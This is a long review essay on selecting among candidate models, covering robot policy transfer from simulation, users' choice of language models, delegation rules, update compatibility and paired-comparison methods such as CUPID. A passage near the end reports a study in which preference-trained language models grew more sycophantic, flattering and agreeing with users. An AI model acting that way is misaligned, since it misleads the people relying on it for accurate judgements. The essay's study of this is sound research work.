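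People can see which inputs the models in these sets use. A decision tree with no split on the risk score does not use it, whereas a saliency map can highlight a tag that the model ignores. But this advantage is mostly limited to tabular data. Rudin and colleagues accept that some problems have no practical interpretable model, and the tasks involving tissue slides and photographs in earlier sections are probably among them.

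*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people's preferences determine which of these models they get. The experiment used 92 models of demand for shared bicycles. Each model added up separate curves for features such as time of day and temperature, plus one to three terms for pairs of features. All explained at least 83% of the variation in demand. The 108 participants, who had management experience, played managers at a bike-sharing company and rated how helpful various models were for finding insights. For 53 participants, an algorithm used the ratings to choose a final model, and the other 55 got one at random.

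The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, but the personalised models did not lead to better work. Participants wrote five insights each, which Rosenberger and colleagues scored out of six for being specific, relevant to the business and analytically complex. The average score was 1.82 with a personalised model and 1.88 with a random one, which was not a significant difference. The two groups also gave similar ratings for usefulness and ease of use.

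Rosenberger and colleagues did not measure accuracy after a change of domain, and the participants were not choosing a model for a new city or season. The result still shows how widely people's choices can vary when they choose a model by how it looks. If one of the 92 models had been clearly the best for some new city, most of the 53 participants would have chosen a different one.

Knowing the new city might not have been enough to pick a better model either. Some participants noticed that rentals peaked between eight and nine in the morning and between five and six in the evening, and concluded that many riders were commuters. A manager opening a branch in a beach resort could see from those peaks that the model would not suit it. But all 92 models learned from the same year of rentals, and a pattern that strong probably appears in every one that predicts well, so the manager would have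 good reason to reject them all but no better one to choose.

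## Does it help when a robot's operator chooses the policy on site?

A robot's mistakes are easier to see than a classifier's. Anyone watching can see a robot walk into a table leg, without needing a saliency map. A robot's policy is the program that controls it, taking in sensor data such as camera images and joint angles and outputting the next movement. Many policies learn in simulation, where falls do no damage, and then have to work on hardware in a place the simulator only approximates.

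An operator usually has many policies to choose from. The reward, the score that training is meant to raise, climbs at first and then fluctuates around a high level, so a single training run leaves many checkpoints that look about equally good. According to *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), engineers typically try some of the promising ones on the robot and keep one that works, a practice the paper calls cherry-picking.

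The choice can matter a great deal. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) trained 60 policies in simulation to make a robot arm pick up a small cube. On the real arm, their success rates ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged about 30%, so a random pick would be about 60 percentage points worse than the best policy on average. But testing one policy took 60 to 75 minutes of robot time, and testing all 60 once took about 65 hours.

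### Randomised simulators and their weak spots

The usual way to prepare a policy for the real world is domain randomisation, or training it in many simulated worlds whose properties vary at random. Training draws each world's properties $\phi$, such as its friction and lighting, from a distribution $P_{DR}(\phi)$. Leibovich and colleagues state the underlying assumption as $P_{DR}(\phi_{\text{real}}) > 0$, meaning that training could have drawn the real world's properties.

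Even if this holds, the policy may do badly in that world. Training raises the average reward over all the draws, and that average can hide a weak region, just as a classifier's test score can. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, drew ground friction from 0.4 to 1.0 when training a four-legged robot. A policy trained this way could earn a high average reward and still fall often on the most slippery ground in that range. *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments* (2025) proposes a separate policy for each terrain because a single policy may struggle to learn the best movements for all of them.

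Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas, that randomising over too wide a range makes policies overcautious. They report that teams now prefer to measure the robot's mechanics precisely and match one simulator to those measurements. That should help with the robot's own body, but not with a floor or a room that nobody measured.

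### The best policy in simulation failed in a real home

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of system for getting a wheeled robot to find objects, such as a couch or a toilet, in homes it had never seen. An end-to-end policy is one network that turns camera images directly into movements. A modular system builds a map of labelled objects and obstacles, uses a learned component to decide where to search, and drives with a conventional planner. A classical system uses the same kind of map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area.

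One study trained four end-to-end policies and tested every system on a simulated benchmark, in one real home, and in a simulated copy of that home built from a 3D scan. Each system had ten attempts in the real home.

| System | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end 1: benchmark's camera settings, object labeller trained on simulated images | 77% | 80% | 0% |
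| End-to-end 2: as 1, with the robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| End-to-end 3: as 2, with an object labeller trained on real images | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| End-to-end 4: as 3, without the final stage of reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Among the four end-to-end policies, the order in reality was nearly the reverse of the order in simulation. Their rank correlation, calculated from the table, is −0.95, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Including the other two systems raises it to 0.44. Gervet and colleagues report a different statistic, which rises from 0.20 for the first policy to 0.60 for the fourth. They call it a correlation between outcomes in matching episodes, but a correlation is undefined for a policy that failed every real episode. For the first two policies, the statistic equals the share of episodes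 that ended the same way in both settings.

The changes that raised the score in simulation had fitted the policies to simulated images. An object labeller trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation but 0.10 on real images. The other two systems use maps that look much the same in simulation and in the real world, which protected their planning components from the mismatch.

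Gervet and colleagues chose the fourth policy because it did best in the real home, then tested it in six homes, where it succeeded in 23% of 60 episodes. If they had relied on the simulator, they would have used the first policy, which never found its object. Ten attempts per policy are weak evidence for the exact order, though. If two equally good policies each make ten attempts and succeed three times in total, one of them will have all three successes about a fifth of the time. Testing on site also could not make up for a weak set of policies. The modular system succeeded in 90% of the same episodes and the classical one in 80%, so the choice between kinds of system mattered far more than the choice among end-to-end policies.

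### A simulator that got the order right

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) found perfect agreement between simulation and the real robot arm. The SO-101 is a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and Hickok built a simulated copy of one on its table. Hickok tested five policies on the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on the real arm. Four were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to control the arm and uses one of the other four policies for grasping.

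| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The rank correlation is 1.00, but every policy's success rate was 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in reality. Some of this gap came from known errors in the simulated copy. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it around, and many of the larger objects were simulated too small.

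A careful copy of the scene can't fully explain the better ranking, because Gervet and colleagues also scanned their test home. The mix of policies being compared probably matters more. Their end-to-end policies differed mainly in how closely they fitted the simulator, which helps in simulation and hurts in the real world. Hickok gave every model the same computing budget and the same simulated demonstrations, most of which varied the lighting, cameras and background. The remaining differences were in general ability, partly from earlier training on large robot datasets, and should show up in both settings. Similarly, the section on validation scores found that source accuracy ranked very different classifiers well and similar ones badly.

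Luck may have helped too. The bottom three policies succeeded 11, 8 and 7 times out of 45 on the real arm, so a few different outcomes would have changed their order.

How well simulation ranks policies also depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five vision-language-action models in three simulators and in 1,115 real trials. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70 in the three simulators. It rose to 0.875 after a little extra training in the best simulator, though according to the study, too much would make policies memorise fixed movements. Someone relying on a simulator therefore needs evidence from real trials that it ranks this kind of policy correctly.

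### Tuning a robot's gait by hand

Margolis and Agrawal gave the operator a more active role by training a single policy that accepts eight extra settings, including step frequency, body height, stance width and how high the feet swing. An operator can change them by remote control while the robot walks, so the candidate pool is a set of gaits inside one network. All the training took place on flat ground, where many ways of walking work equally well and ordinary training settles on one at random. On other terrain, a robot that crouches can pass under a bar and one that lifts its feet high can climb stairs.

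On the real robot, a pilot raised the feet to climb kerbs and stairs, lowered the body to crawl under a 22-centimetre bar, adjusted step frequency and foot height to get through thick bushes, and widened the stance just before someone shoved the robot. Margolis and Agrawal give no success counts for these demonstrations. Their numerical comparison is in simulation, against a policy trained the same way but without the gait settings. They compared performance on ground scattered with platforms up to 16 centimetres high, which none of the policies were trained on, and power use on flat ground.

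| Gait | Average survival on platforms, as a share of a 10-second run | Power at 1 metre per second on flat ground |
|---|---|---|
| Trotting (diagonal legs together) | 88% | 24 watts |
| Pacing (legs on the same side together) | 87% | 25 watts |
| Bounding (front legs, then hind legs) | 82% | 39 watts |
| Pronking (all four legs together) | 82% | 43 watts |
| Policy without gait settings | 83% | 35 watts |

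On the platforms, the best gait beat the policy without settings by five points, but it beat the average of the four gaits by only about three, which is the most an operator could gain there by choosing the gait well. The choice matters more for power use, and pronking uses more power than the policy without settings. The settings also made the robot somewhat worse at sprinting on flat ground.

In later work, software mostly chooses the gait. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained one policy to use 11 gaits on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground, then froze it and trained a second policy to pick the gait. The person only chooses the goal, such as low power or a steady body. Every gait was best for some combination of terrain, speed and goal. A comparison policy that could form its own gait was usually not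 the best, which suggests that training had settled on one way of moving that did reasonably well everywhere. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a real robot that trotted over a 17.5-centimetre obstacle and bounded over a higher one when told to move at 2 metres per second.

These selectors learn in simulation, so they can choose badly where the simulation is inaccurate. Thick bushes are hard to simulate, and a depth camera can't tell them from a wall. A pilot can see that they are bushes and push through. A person on site probably helps most in cases like this.

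### Rules that need little or no robot time

Khor and Weng propose to replace cherry-picking with a worst-case score. They run each policy in simulation, record how often each state occurs, $q(s)$, and the reward $\psi(s)$ there, and then look for the least favourable distribution $\rho$ that stays close to $q$:

$$\min_{\rho}\ \sum_s \psi(s)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k .$$

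Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 in 95% of states and 0 in the rest, while policy B earns 0.93 everywhere. A has the higher average, 0.95. With $k = 0.5$, the worst case puts about 20% of the weight on the states where A earns 0, so A's score falls to about 0.80, below B's 0.93.

One test of the rule used 13 checkpoints for a humanoid robot stepping in place. The training reward had a negative rank correlation with real performance, and the ordinary simulated score's correlation stayed below 0.25. The worst-case score's correlation reached 0.55 at the best value of $k$. On uneven, slippery ground, with five checkpoints and a reward for stability, using the worst-case score raised the correlation from −0.3 to as much as 0.9. With a broader reward, the simulator already ranked the checkpoints in the correct order.

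The best value of $k$ was known only after the real tests, and Khor and Weng offer no reliable way to set it beforehand. They also present a proof that the worst-case ranking is never less reliable, but the proof assumes that shifting weight towards bad outcomes reduces the variance of the reward. This assumption fails if, for example, a robot falls in 1% of trials and the worst case raises this to 10%, because the variance then rises from about 0.01 to 0.09.

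For each policy, Leibovich and colleagues record the network's internal activity during training and fit a probability distribution to it. They then feed the network a few images from the real robot and measure how likely the resulting activity is under that distribution. A low likelihood means that the real scene differs from what the policy was trained on. They rescale this likelihood and the policy's score in simulation to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the two.

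The combined score ranked the 60 policies better than simulation alone in 87% of 225 variants. The results were similar with 64, 100 or 704 real images, and collecting them didn't require running the policies on the robot. But the gain depended on how good the simulated test was. The rank correlation improved by 53% on average when that test used a single fixed appearance, and by only 5% when it varied the scene heavily. These results all come from one task, lifting a cube.

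*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) compares a policy's movements with recordings of successful runs, which a person can make by steering the robot. The usual measure is the average difference between the two, but averaging can hide a single fatal mistake among many good movements. *RACE* scores each step 1 if the difference is within the normal variation between successful runs and lower if it is larger, then multiplies the scores together along the run. If a policy scores 0.5 at the second of ten steps and 1 at the others, the running product averages 0.55, compared with 0.95 if the 0.5 comes at the last step.

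Kim and colleagues checked the rankings with 1,800 attempts on a real arm. For one type of policy, the ordinary validation error ranked the checkpoints in roughly reverse order, while RACE's rankings were consistent with the real results on all three tasks. In simulation, RACE's top choice among 12 checkpoints was the best in 44% of training runs, and the best was among its top three in 75%. That makes it more useful for shortlisting checkpoints than for making the final choice, and Kim and colleagues say the chosen checkpoints still need testing on the robot. They also adjusted the scoring to each task. With one setting for all tasks, the rank correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

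*Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a mixed rule in which engineers shortlist the policies that do best in simulation, then choose among them with real tests. This works only if the shortlist contains a good policy. Of the four end-to-end policies in the home study, the two that did best in simulation both scored zero in the real tests.

### What the operator's judgement adds

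None of these studies isolates the benefit of a human choice. Gervet and colleagues chose their policy by counting successes, and a script given the same counts would have made the same choice. Khor and Weng compared their rule with other scores but not with an engineer's choice. Margolis and Agrawal's pilot did use judgement, but no one else drove the same course with a fixed gait or with software choosing the gait.

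An operator's judgement is most useful when trials are few. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) describes a robot competition where each team had only a few chances a day to run its policies on the real robot, and it calls finding the best checkpoint an open problem. Separating close policies by counting successes takes many more attempts than that. If the top two policies on the SO-101 arm have true success rates of 64% and 53%, ten attempts with each would put the weaker one ahead 23% of the time and leave them tied 16% of the time. As with labelled examples, choosing the weaker of two such close policies matters little, and telling a 64% policy from a 16% one takes only a handful of attempts.

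Part of the data for a proper test exists, because Leibovich and colleagues know how often each of their 60 policies succeeds on the real arm. They could show operators the workplace and a short recording of each policy in simulation, ask them to pick one, and compare the picks with a random choice, the policy ranked highest by the researchers' own score, and the best policy in the pool.

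## Do users choose well among general-purpose AI models?

Users of a general-purpose language model help create its target distribution, because they decide which jobs to give it. A robot's operator, by contrast, picks a policy for a workplace that already exists. The same language model can write emails, check contracts or explain calculus. If a user who trusts it only with arithmetic starts to trust it with contracts too, the target distribution changes from arithmetic alone to a mixture of both.

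In the first section, a model's accuracy in deployment was the average of its accuracy in each region, weighted by that region's share of the inputs. Swapping models changed the accuracies but not the shares. With a general-purpose model, a swap can change the shares too, because people give more kinds of work to a model that has impressed them.

### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, put this into a formula. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the probability that a person who uses $f$ asks it question $x$. The model's human-deployed performance is

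$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)) .$$

An ordinary benchmark replaces $h(x \mid f)$ with a distribution $p(x)$ that is the same for every model. If one model gets right everything that another gets right, and more, it can never score lower on such a benchmark. Vafa and colleagues prove that this guarantee disappears when people choose the questions. For any such pair, some pattern of use gives the weaker model the higher score, as long as neither model gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

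In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is odd because students learn single-variable calculus first. Users of the weaker model soon learn to ask it only arithmetic questions, and every answer is right. Users of the stronger model see it handle advanced problems, decide that it can do all of mathematics, and ask all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of the answers are wrong.

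The error rate leaves out the extra work the stronger model does. With 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and no wrong ones, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefits are 100 and $200 - 100c$, so the weaker model is better only when $c$ is above 1. The second user is probably better off when brainstorming, but the first is better off when asking about drug doses.

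### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people form these expectations. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for how people apply what they learn from one answer to another question. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, a person's belief, after seeing model $f$'s answer to $x'$, that $f$ will answer $x$ correctly.

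The survey produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two collections of benchmark tests. Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, as they should when the questions are unrelated, such as one about a television sitcom and one about arithmetic. After each stage, the researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. On new pairs, BERT's predictions had an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

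They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. For a question where people's belief is $b$, and $y$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b) .$$

A right answer scores higher if people expected it, and a wrong answer scores higher if people doubted the model. The number $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ confident that it is right, which is 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99% at $\alpha = 99$. Dividing the average by its highest possible value puts every score between 0 and 1. The table shows five of the eight models.

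| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the two lower thresholds and the worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely where mistakes have serious consequences.

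This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The eight scores at the 99% threshold lie within 1.3 points of each other, and each is an average over 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scoring also hides the main advantage of a larger model, which is that it gets fewer questions wrong. When a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, about 98% of the score for a model with 70% accuracy depends on the questions it gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible value cancels out the number of those questions. The result is roughly the average doubt people felt about the questions the model got wrong, which was a little under 40% for every model.

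Suppose a small model gets 40% of questions wrong and a large one gets 15% wrong. Suppose also that, on the questions each model gets wrong, people put the chance of a right answer at 61% for the small model and 63% for the large one. The large model then scores worse at the 99% threshold. But if users asked each question with a probability equal to their belief that the model would answer it correctly, then for every 100 questions they considered, they would get about 24 wrong answers from the small model and about 9 from the large one.

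The safer reading is that the larger models made fewer mistakes, but people found those mistakes no easier to predict. This is partly because participants did not know which model they were judging, so they could judge GPT-4 only by the answers they saw. More of those answers were right, which raised people's expectations even for the questions GPT-4 would get wrong. Some mistakes were also hard for anyone to predict. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

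All eight models date from 2023, and people have had years of practice with chatbots since then. The survey also showed participants one earlier answer at a time, but a regular user sees hundreds. The scores therefore don't establish how well today's users predict today's models.

Newer models can still be much weaker in one domain than in another, which could mislead a user. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) lists the scores of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Of two models released in 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scores 80.9% on MMLU-Pro and 19.3% on AIME, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scores 76.0% and 83.7%. Someone who chose Llama 4 Maverick for competition mathematics because of its higher MMLU-Pro score would have a selection regret of 64 points.

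### Relying on AI outside its training domain

After picking a model, a user still decides whether to accept each answer. Users could then avoid much of the harm from domain mismatch if they noticed when a case was unlike the training data.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this on three tasks, with 1,296 crowdworkers in each. In two, which used the COMPAS and ICPSR datasets, people predicted whether a defendant would break the law or the terms of release. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each person judged ten cases similar to the AI model's training data and ten that differed, such as younger defendants or shorter biographies. One of the six groups worked without help, and the table compares its accuracy with the model's.

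| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller, mainly because the AI was less accurate, and it nearly closed on the defendant tasks. People with help did not beat the AI by a statistically significant margin in any task.

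On the defendant tasks, people's decisions matched the AI's about 10 points less often on unfamiliar cases. The match also fell among people who never saw the AI's predictions, so some of the drop must come from people and the AI judging those cases differently, rather than from caution about the AI. On the ICPSR data, people agreed less with the AI's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases, and in most groups they also agreed less with its right ones. In the profession task, people agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases, by less than 4 points, although it was about 7 points less accurate on them.

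Chiang and Yin studied the same question in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that the study found people relied on the AI more when cases came from outside its training distribution, a result they call surprising.

People's reliance on an AI may depend on how sure they are of their own judgement, regardless of the AI's accuracy, which would reconcile these results. Liu and colleagues suggest this for the biographies, where people may have turned to the AI because a short text gave them too little to go on. If so, people will rely on an AI most in the unfamiliar cases that they also find difficult. Their confidence was a poor guide to their own accuracy, since people working alone were about 5 points more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. Letting people change details of a case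 to see how the AI's prediction changed made no reliable difference to their accuracy.

### Marking out what a model may handle

A moderator with thousands of comments to check doesn't have time to judge every model answer. Lai and colleagues propose conditional delegation, in which people decide before deployment which inputs a model may handle. If a model is 95% accurate in region A and 60% accurate in region B, the user can choose its target distribution by letting it handle A and keeping B for human review or another model.

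Lai and colleagues trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments to flag toxic ones, and also applied it to comments from Reddit, a collection of discussion forums. Its score on a measure that accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit. Even when the classifier flagged only comments it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic, 42% of its flags on Reddit were false alarms. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of it on a real Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged so many harmless comments.

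In the experiment, 240 crowdworkers each wrote at least ten keyword rules. For three-quarters of them, a classifier could flag a comment only if it contained one of the worker's keywords. These workers could search the comments and read the classifier's predictions, in some cases with explanations, but weren't told which predictions were right. The other workers' rules flagged every comment containing a keyword, as Reddit moderators' rules already do. Half of each group worked on Wikipedia comments and half on Reddit comments.

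The workers' rules made the classifier significantly more precise in both settings, so more of its flags were right. On Wikipedia comments, the classifier and the rules together also beat the plain keywords, but on Reddit the average precision of the workers' rules was about the same with and without the classifier ($p = 0.864$). When Lai and colleagues applied all of a worker's rules together, workers who had seen a list of the classifier's most-used words did significantly worse than those who had never seen the classifier. A team that already had keyword rules would therefore have gained nothing by adding this classifier on Reddit.

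For example, the classifier misled people about one swear word. Between 55% and 70% of the workers who saw its predictions chose that word as a rule, for both Wikipedia and Reddit. The word is a good sign of an attack in a Wikipedia comment, but people on Reddit often use it in harmless ones. Among the workers who had only keywords to rely on, it was not among the ten most common choices for Reddit. Some of them probably knew how people write on Reddit, or found out by reading the comments, and they had no predictions to distract them.

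The study is a limited test of knowledge about the deployment setting because the workers weren't moderators, who would know their forum better. The measures also mostly rewarded precision, so a set of rules could do well while missing many toxic comments. Still, workers with no special training improved a classifier in an unfamiliar domain without any correct labels. The selection methods in earlier sections that used only source data often failed to do this.

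### When an update undoes what a user has learned

Users' knowledge of where a model is reliable can become outdated when the model changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make a model more accurate but make a person working with it less accurate as a team.

Suppose a model gets every case right in region A and half the cases right in region B, and the two regions are equally common. Its user has learned to accept its answers in A and to decide cases in B without it, with 80% accuracy. The model alone is 75% accurate, and the team is 90% accurate. The developer then releases an update that gets 90% right in A and 95% in B. The model alone is now 92.5% accurate, but a user who keeps the old habit gets 90% right in A and 80% in B, or 85% overall. The user would do better to accept every answer from the new model, but can't know that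 until they have seen enough cases.

The forget fraction from the section on overfitting measures the damage here. The updated model gets 5% of all cases newly wrong and 22.5% newly right. The user sees none of the gains, which are all in B, but all of the losses, so the team's accuracy drops by 5 points. Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits the user's earlier experience of the model. In their tests on three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty during retraining for errors on cases the old model got right. Developers can vary the penalty to trade some accuracy for compatibility, and some of the resulting models were both more compatible and more accurate than the old one.

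Automatic routing could cause a similar problem without any update. A router is software that chooses a model for each prompt, often to save money. One system that Nguyen and colleagues describe calls an expensive model only when needed, and another sorts prompts into easy and hard ones. Users may think of such a service as one assistant even though several models answer. If the strong model solves a difficult problem, they may then trust the service with a question that looks easy, which the router passes to a weaker model.

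Routing spares people from choosing a model for every task, and the router's developer may have far more data on each model's accuracy than any user. But the developer also decides what counts as a good answer and how much to spend on one. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that routers usually treat each prompt separately and don't learn a particular user's preferences over time.

### Matching users to models by paired comparison

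Nguyen and colleagues instead try to find one model that a person or organisation can use long term, such as an assistant for a small clinic. Their method, CUPID, assumes that people struggle to describe what they want but can say which of two answers they prefer. In each round, the user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one.

CUPID gives each model $u$ an unknown value $f(u)$ to the user, and assumes that the user prefers model $u$ to model $v$ with probability

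$$P(u \succ v) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(u) - f(v)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve and $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent the user's choices are. If the two values differ by $\sigma$, the user picks the better model 76% of the time. The method also assumes that similar models have similar values, so a comparison between two models carries some information about the others.

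CUPID chooses which models to show next by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each model's estimated value. A model with an estimate of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4 can rank above one with 0.5 and 0.1, because the user might like it much more. The method also keeps estimating which goals matter to the user, such as speed or low cost, and penalizes expensive models if the search is using up its budget too fast. Users can add a comment such as "I want a cheaper model", which raises the scores of models that fit.

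In simulations with 25 OpenAI models, CUPID always settled on one that met the user's requirements. A method modelled on a public leaderboard, which picks pairs of models by their past wins, did so in 20% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of user. The users in these simulations were language models, and their requirements were listed features such as price or the ability to read images. CUPID also did much better than the leaderboard method in a test of finding the best of 37 models at mathematics, where the simulated user always preferred the model with the higher score on AIME 2025. But because preference matched accuracy by design, this test couldn't show whether real users prefer more accurate models, which is the main doubt about choosing models this way.

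In the human study, 51 participants used CUPID and the leaderboard method side by side without knowing which was which. They then tried the model each method had picked on new prompts and rated both models from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of participants who rated CUPID's choice higher than, the same as, or lower than the leaderboard method's choice.

| Task | Participants | Quality: higher / same / lower | Budget: higher / same / lower |
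|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with stated requirements | 14 | 36% / 7% / 57% | 50% / 43% / 7% |
| Text, in a field the participant chose | 12 | 17% / 33% / 50% | 58% / 25% / 17% |
| Text, free choice | 15 | 67% / 20% / 13% | 60% / 27% / 13% |
| Images, free choice | 10 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 70% / 20% / 10% |
| All | 51 | 43% / 24% / 33% | 59% / 29% / 12% |

Overall, CUPID's choices were clearly better than the leaderboard method's on budget and about equal on quality ($p = 0.496$). This is a useful result, although the leaderboard method ignored cost and participants saw what each method had spent before they rated it. The difference between tasks is more relevant here, as CUPID's choices did well when people followed their taste and poorly when they had stated requirements or a subject they knew. The groups are too small to be sure of this, and none of the differences in quality was statistically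 significant.

Most people probably choose a model from a menu of names or keep the one they already use. The study didn't test these habits, so it doesn't show whether either of its methods works better.

### Does the preferred model make fewer mistakes?

The human study did not measure accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that preference may not reflect a model's true quality. Other recent evidence suggests that it may also reflect how a model was trained. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people in 52 countries talked to four language models at once without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been trained further on people's earlier preferences, one on each user's own and one on everyone's combined. Participants preferred these two to the original model and to a model given only a description of the user.

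The two trained models were also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users), wrote longer answers, and did more to build a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in short tests, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the effects could be harmful in the long run. They did not test whether the preferred models made more mistakes, but someone who wants a model to find faults in a contract or a diagnosis has reason to worry about a test that favours agreement.

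They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted an individual's choice far less accurately than that person's own earlier choices did. This weakens the evidence from CUPID's simulations, because CUPID is meant to find the right model for an individual.

If the user can tell which answer is right, a paired comparison works like a label on an input where two models disagree, as in the section on labelling. Suppose that when two models give different answers, the more accurate one is right 75% of the time. In 40% of these cases, the user can check the answers and picks the right one. In the other 60%, the user judges by tone and picks the less accurate but more agreeable model 80% of the time. The user then prefers the more accurate model in $0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 42\%$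 of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons would make the user more likely to choose the less accurate model overall.

With these numbers, users prefer the more accurate model only if they can check more than about 55% of the answers. They can raise that share by testing models on questions they can already answer, such as what is wrong with a contract whose faults came to light last year. For high-stakes work, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding expert-validated test prompts, but their study did not try this.

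## When does human selection fail, and how do the alternatives compare?

Choosing a model does not improve any of the candidates. If ten classifiers all tell cows from camels by the ground the animals stand on, each scores about 50% on a farm where the animals stand on grass and sand equally often, and so does the best of the ten. Selection regret is then close to zero, although the choice has achieved nothing. The farmer can detect this by labelling 20 randomly chosen pictures. A classifier with 50% accuracy gets 16 or more right less than 1% of the time, while one with 90% accuracy does so 96% of the time. If no candidate gets at least 16 right, the farmer should reject them all.

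Adding candidate models does not always help. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to pick four language models to work on questions together. Some methods picked better teams when the pool grew from 8 models to 16. At 32 models, several improved little further or got worse, probably because the extra candidates included much weaker models.

### Good scores by luck

With many candidates and few labels, some model will score well by chance. Suppose that 50 models are each exactly 80% accurate on the target data, make their mistakes independently, and answer the same 20 labelled examples. The probability that a given model gets at least 19 right is

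$$20 \times 0.8^{19} \times 0.2 + 0.8^{20} \approx 0.069 ,$$

and the probability that at least one of the 50 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.069)^{50} \approx 0.97 .$$

The person choosing will therefore almost certainly see a model that scores 95% or more, and 44% of the time will see a perfect score. All the models are equally good, so the choice doesn't result in a worse model. But the person expects 95% accuracy and gets 80%, and may deploy the model in a setting that needs 90%.

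If one of the 50 models were 90% accurate, it would get the top score on 20 labels only about 14% of the time, with ties broken at random. With two possible answers per example, the bound in the section on labelling requires about 370 random labels to find that model with 95% confidence.

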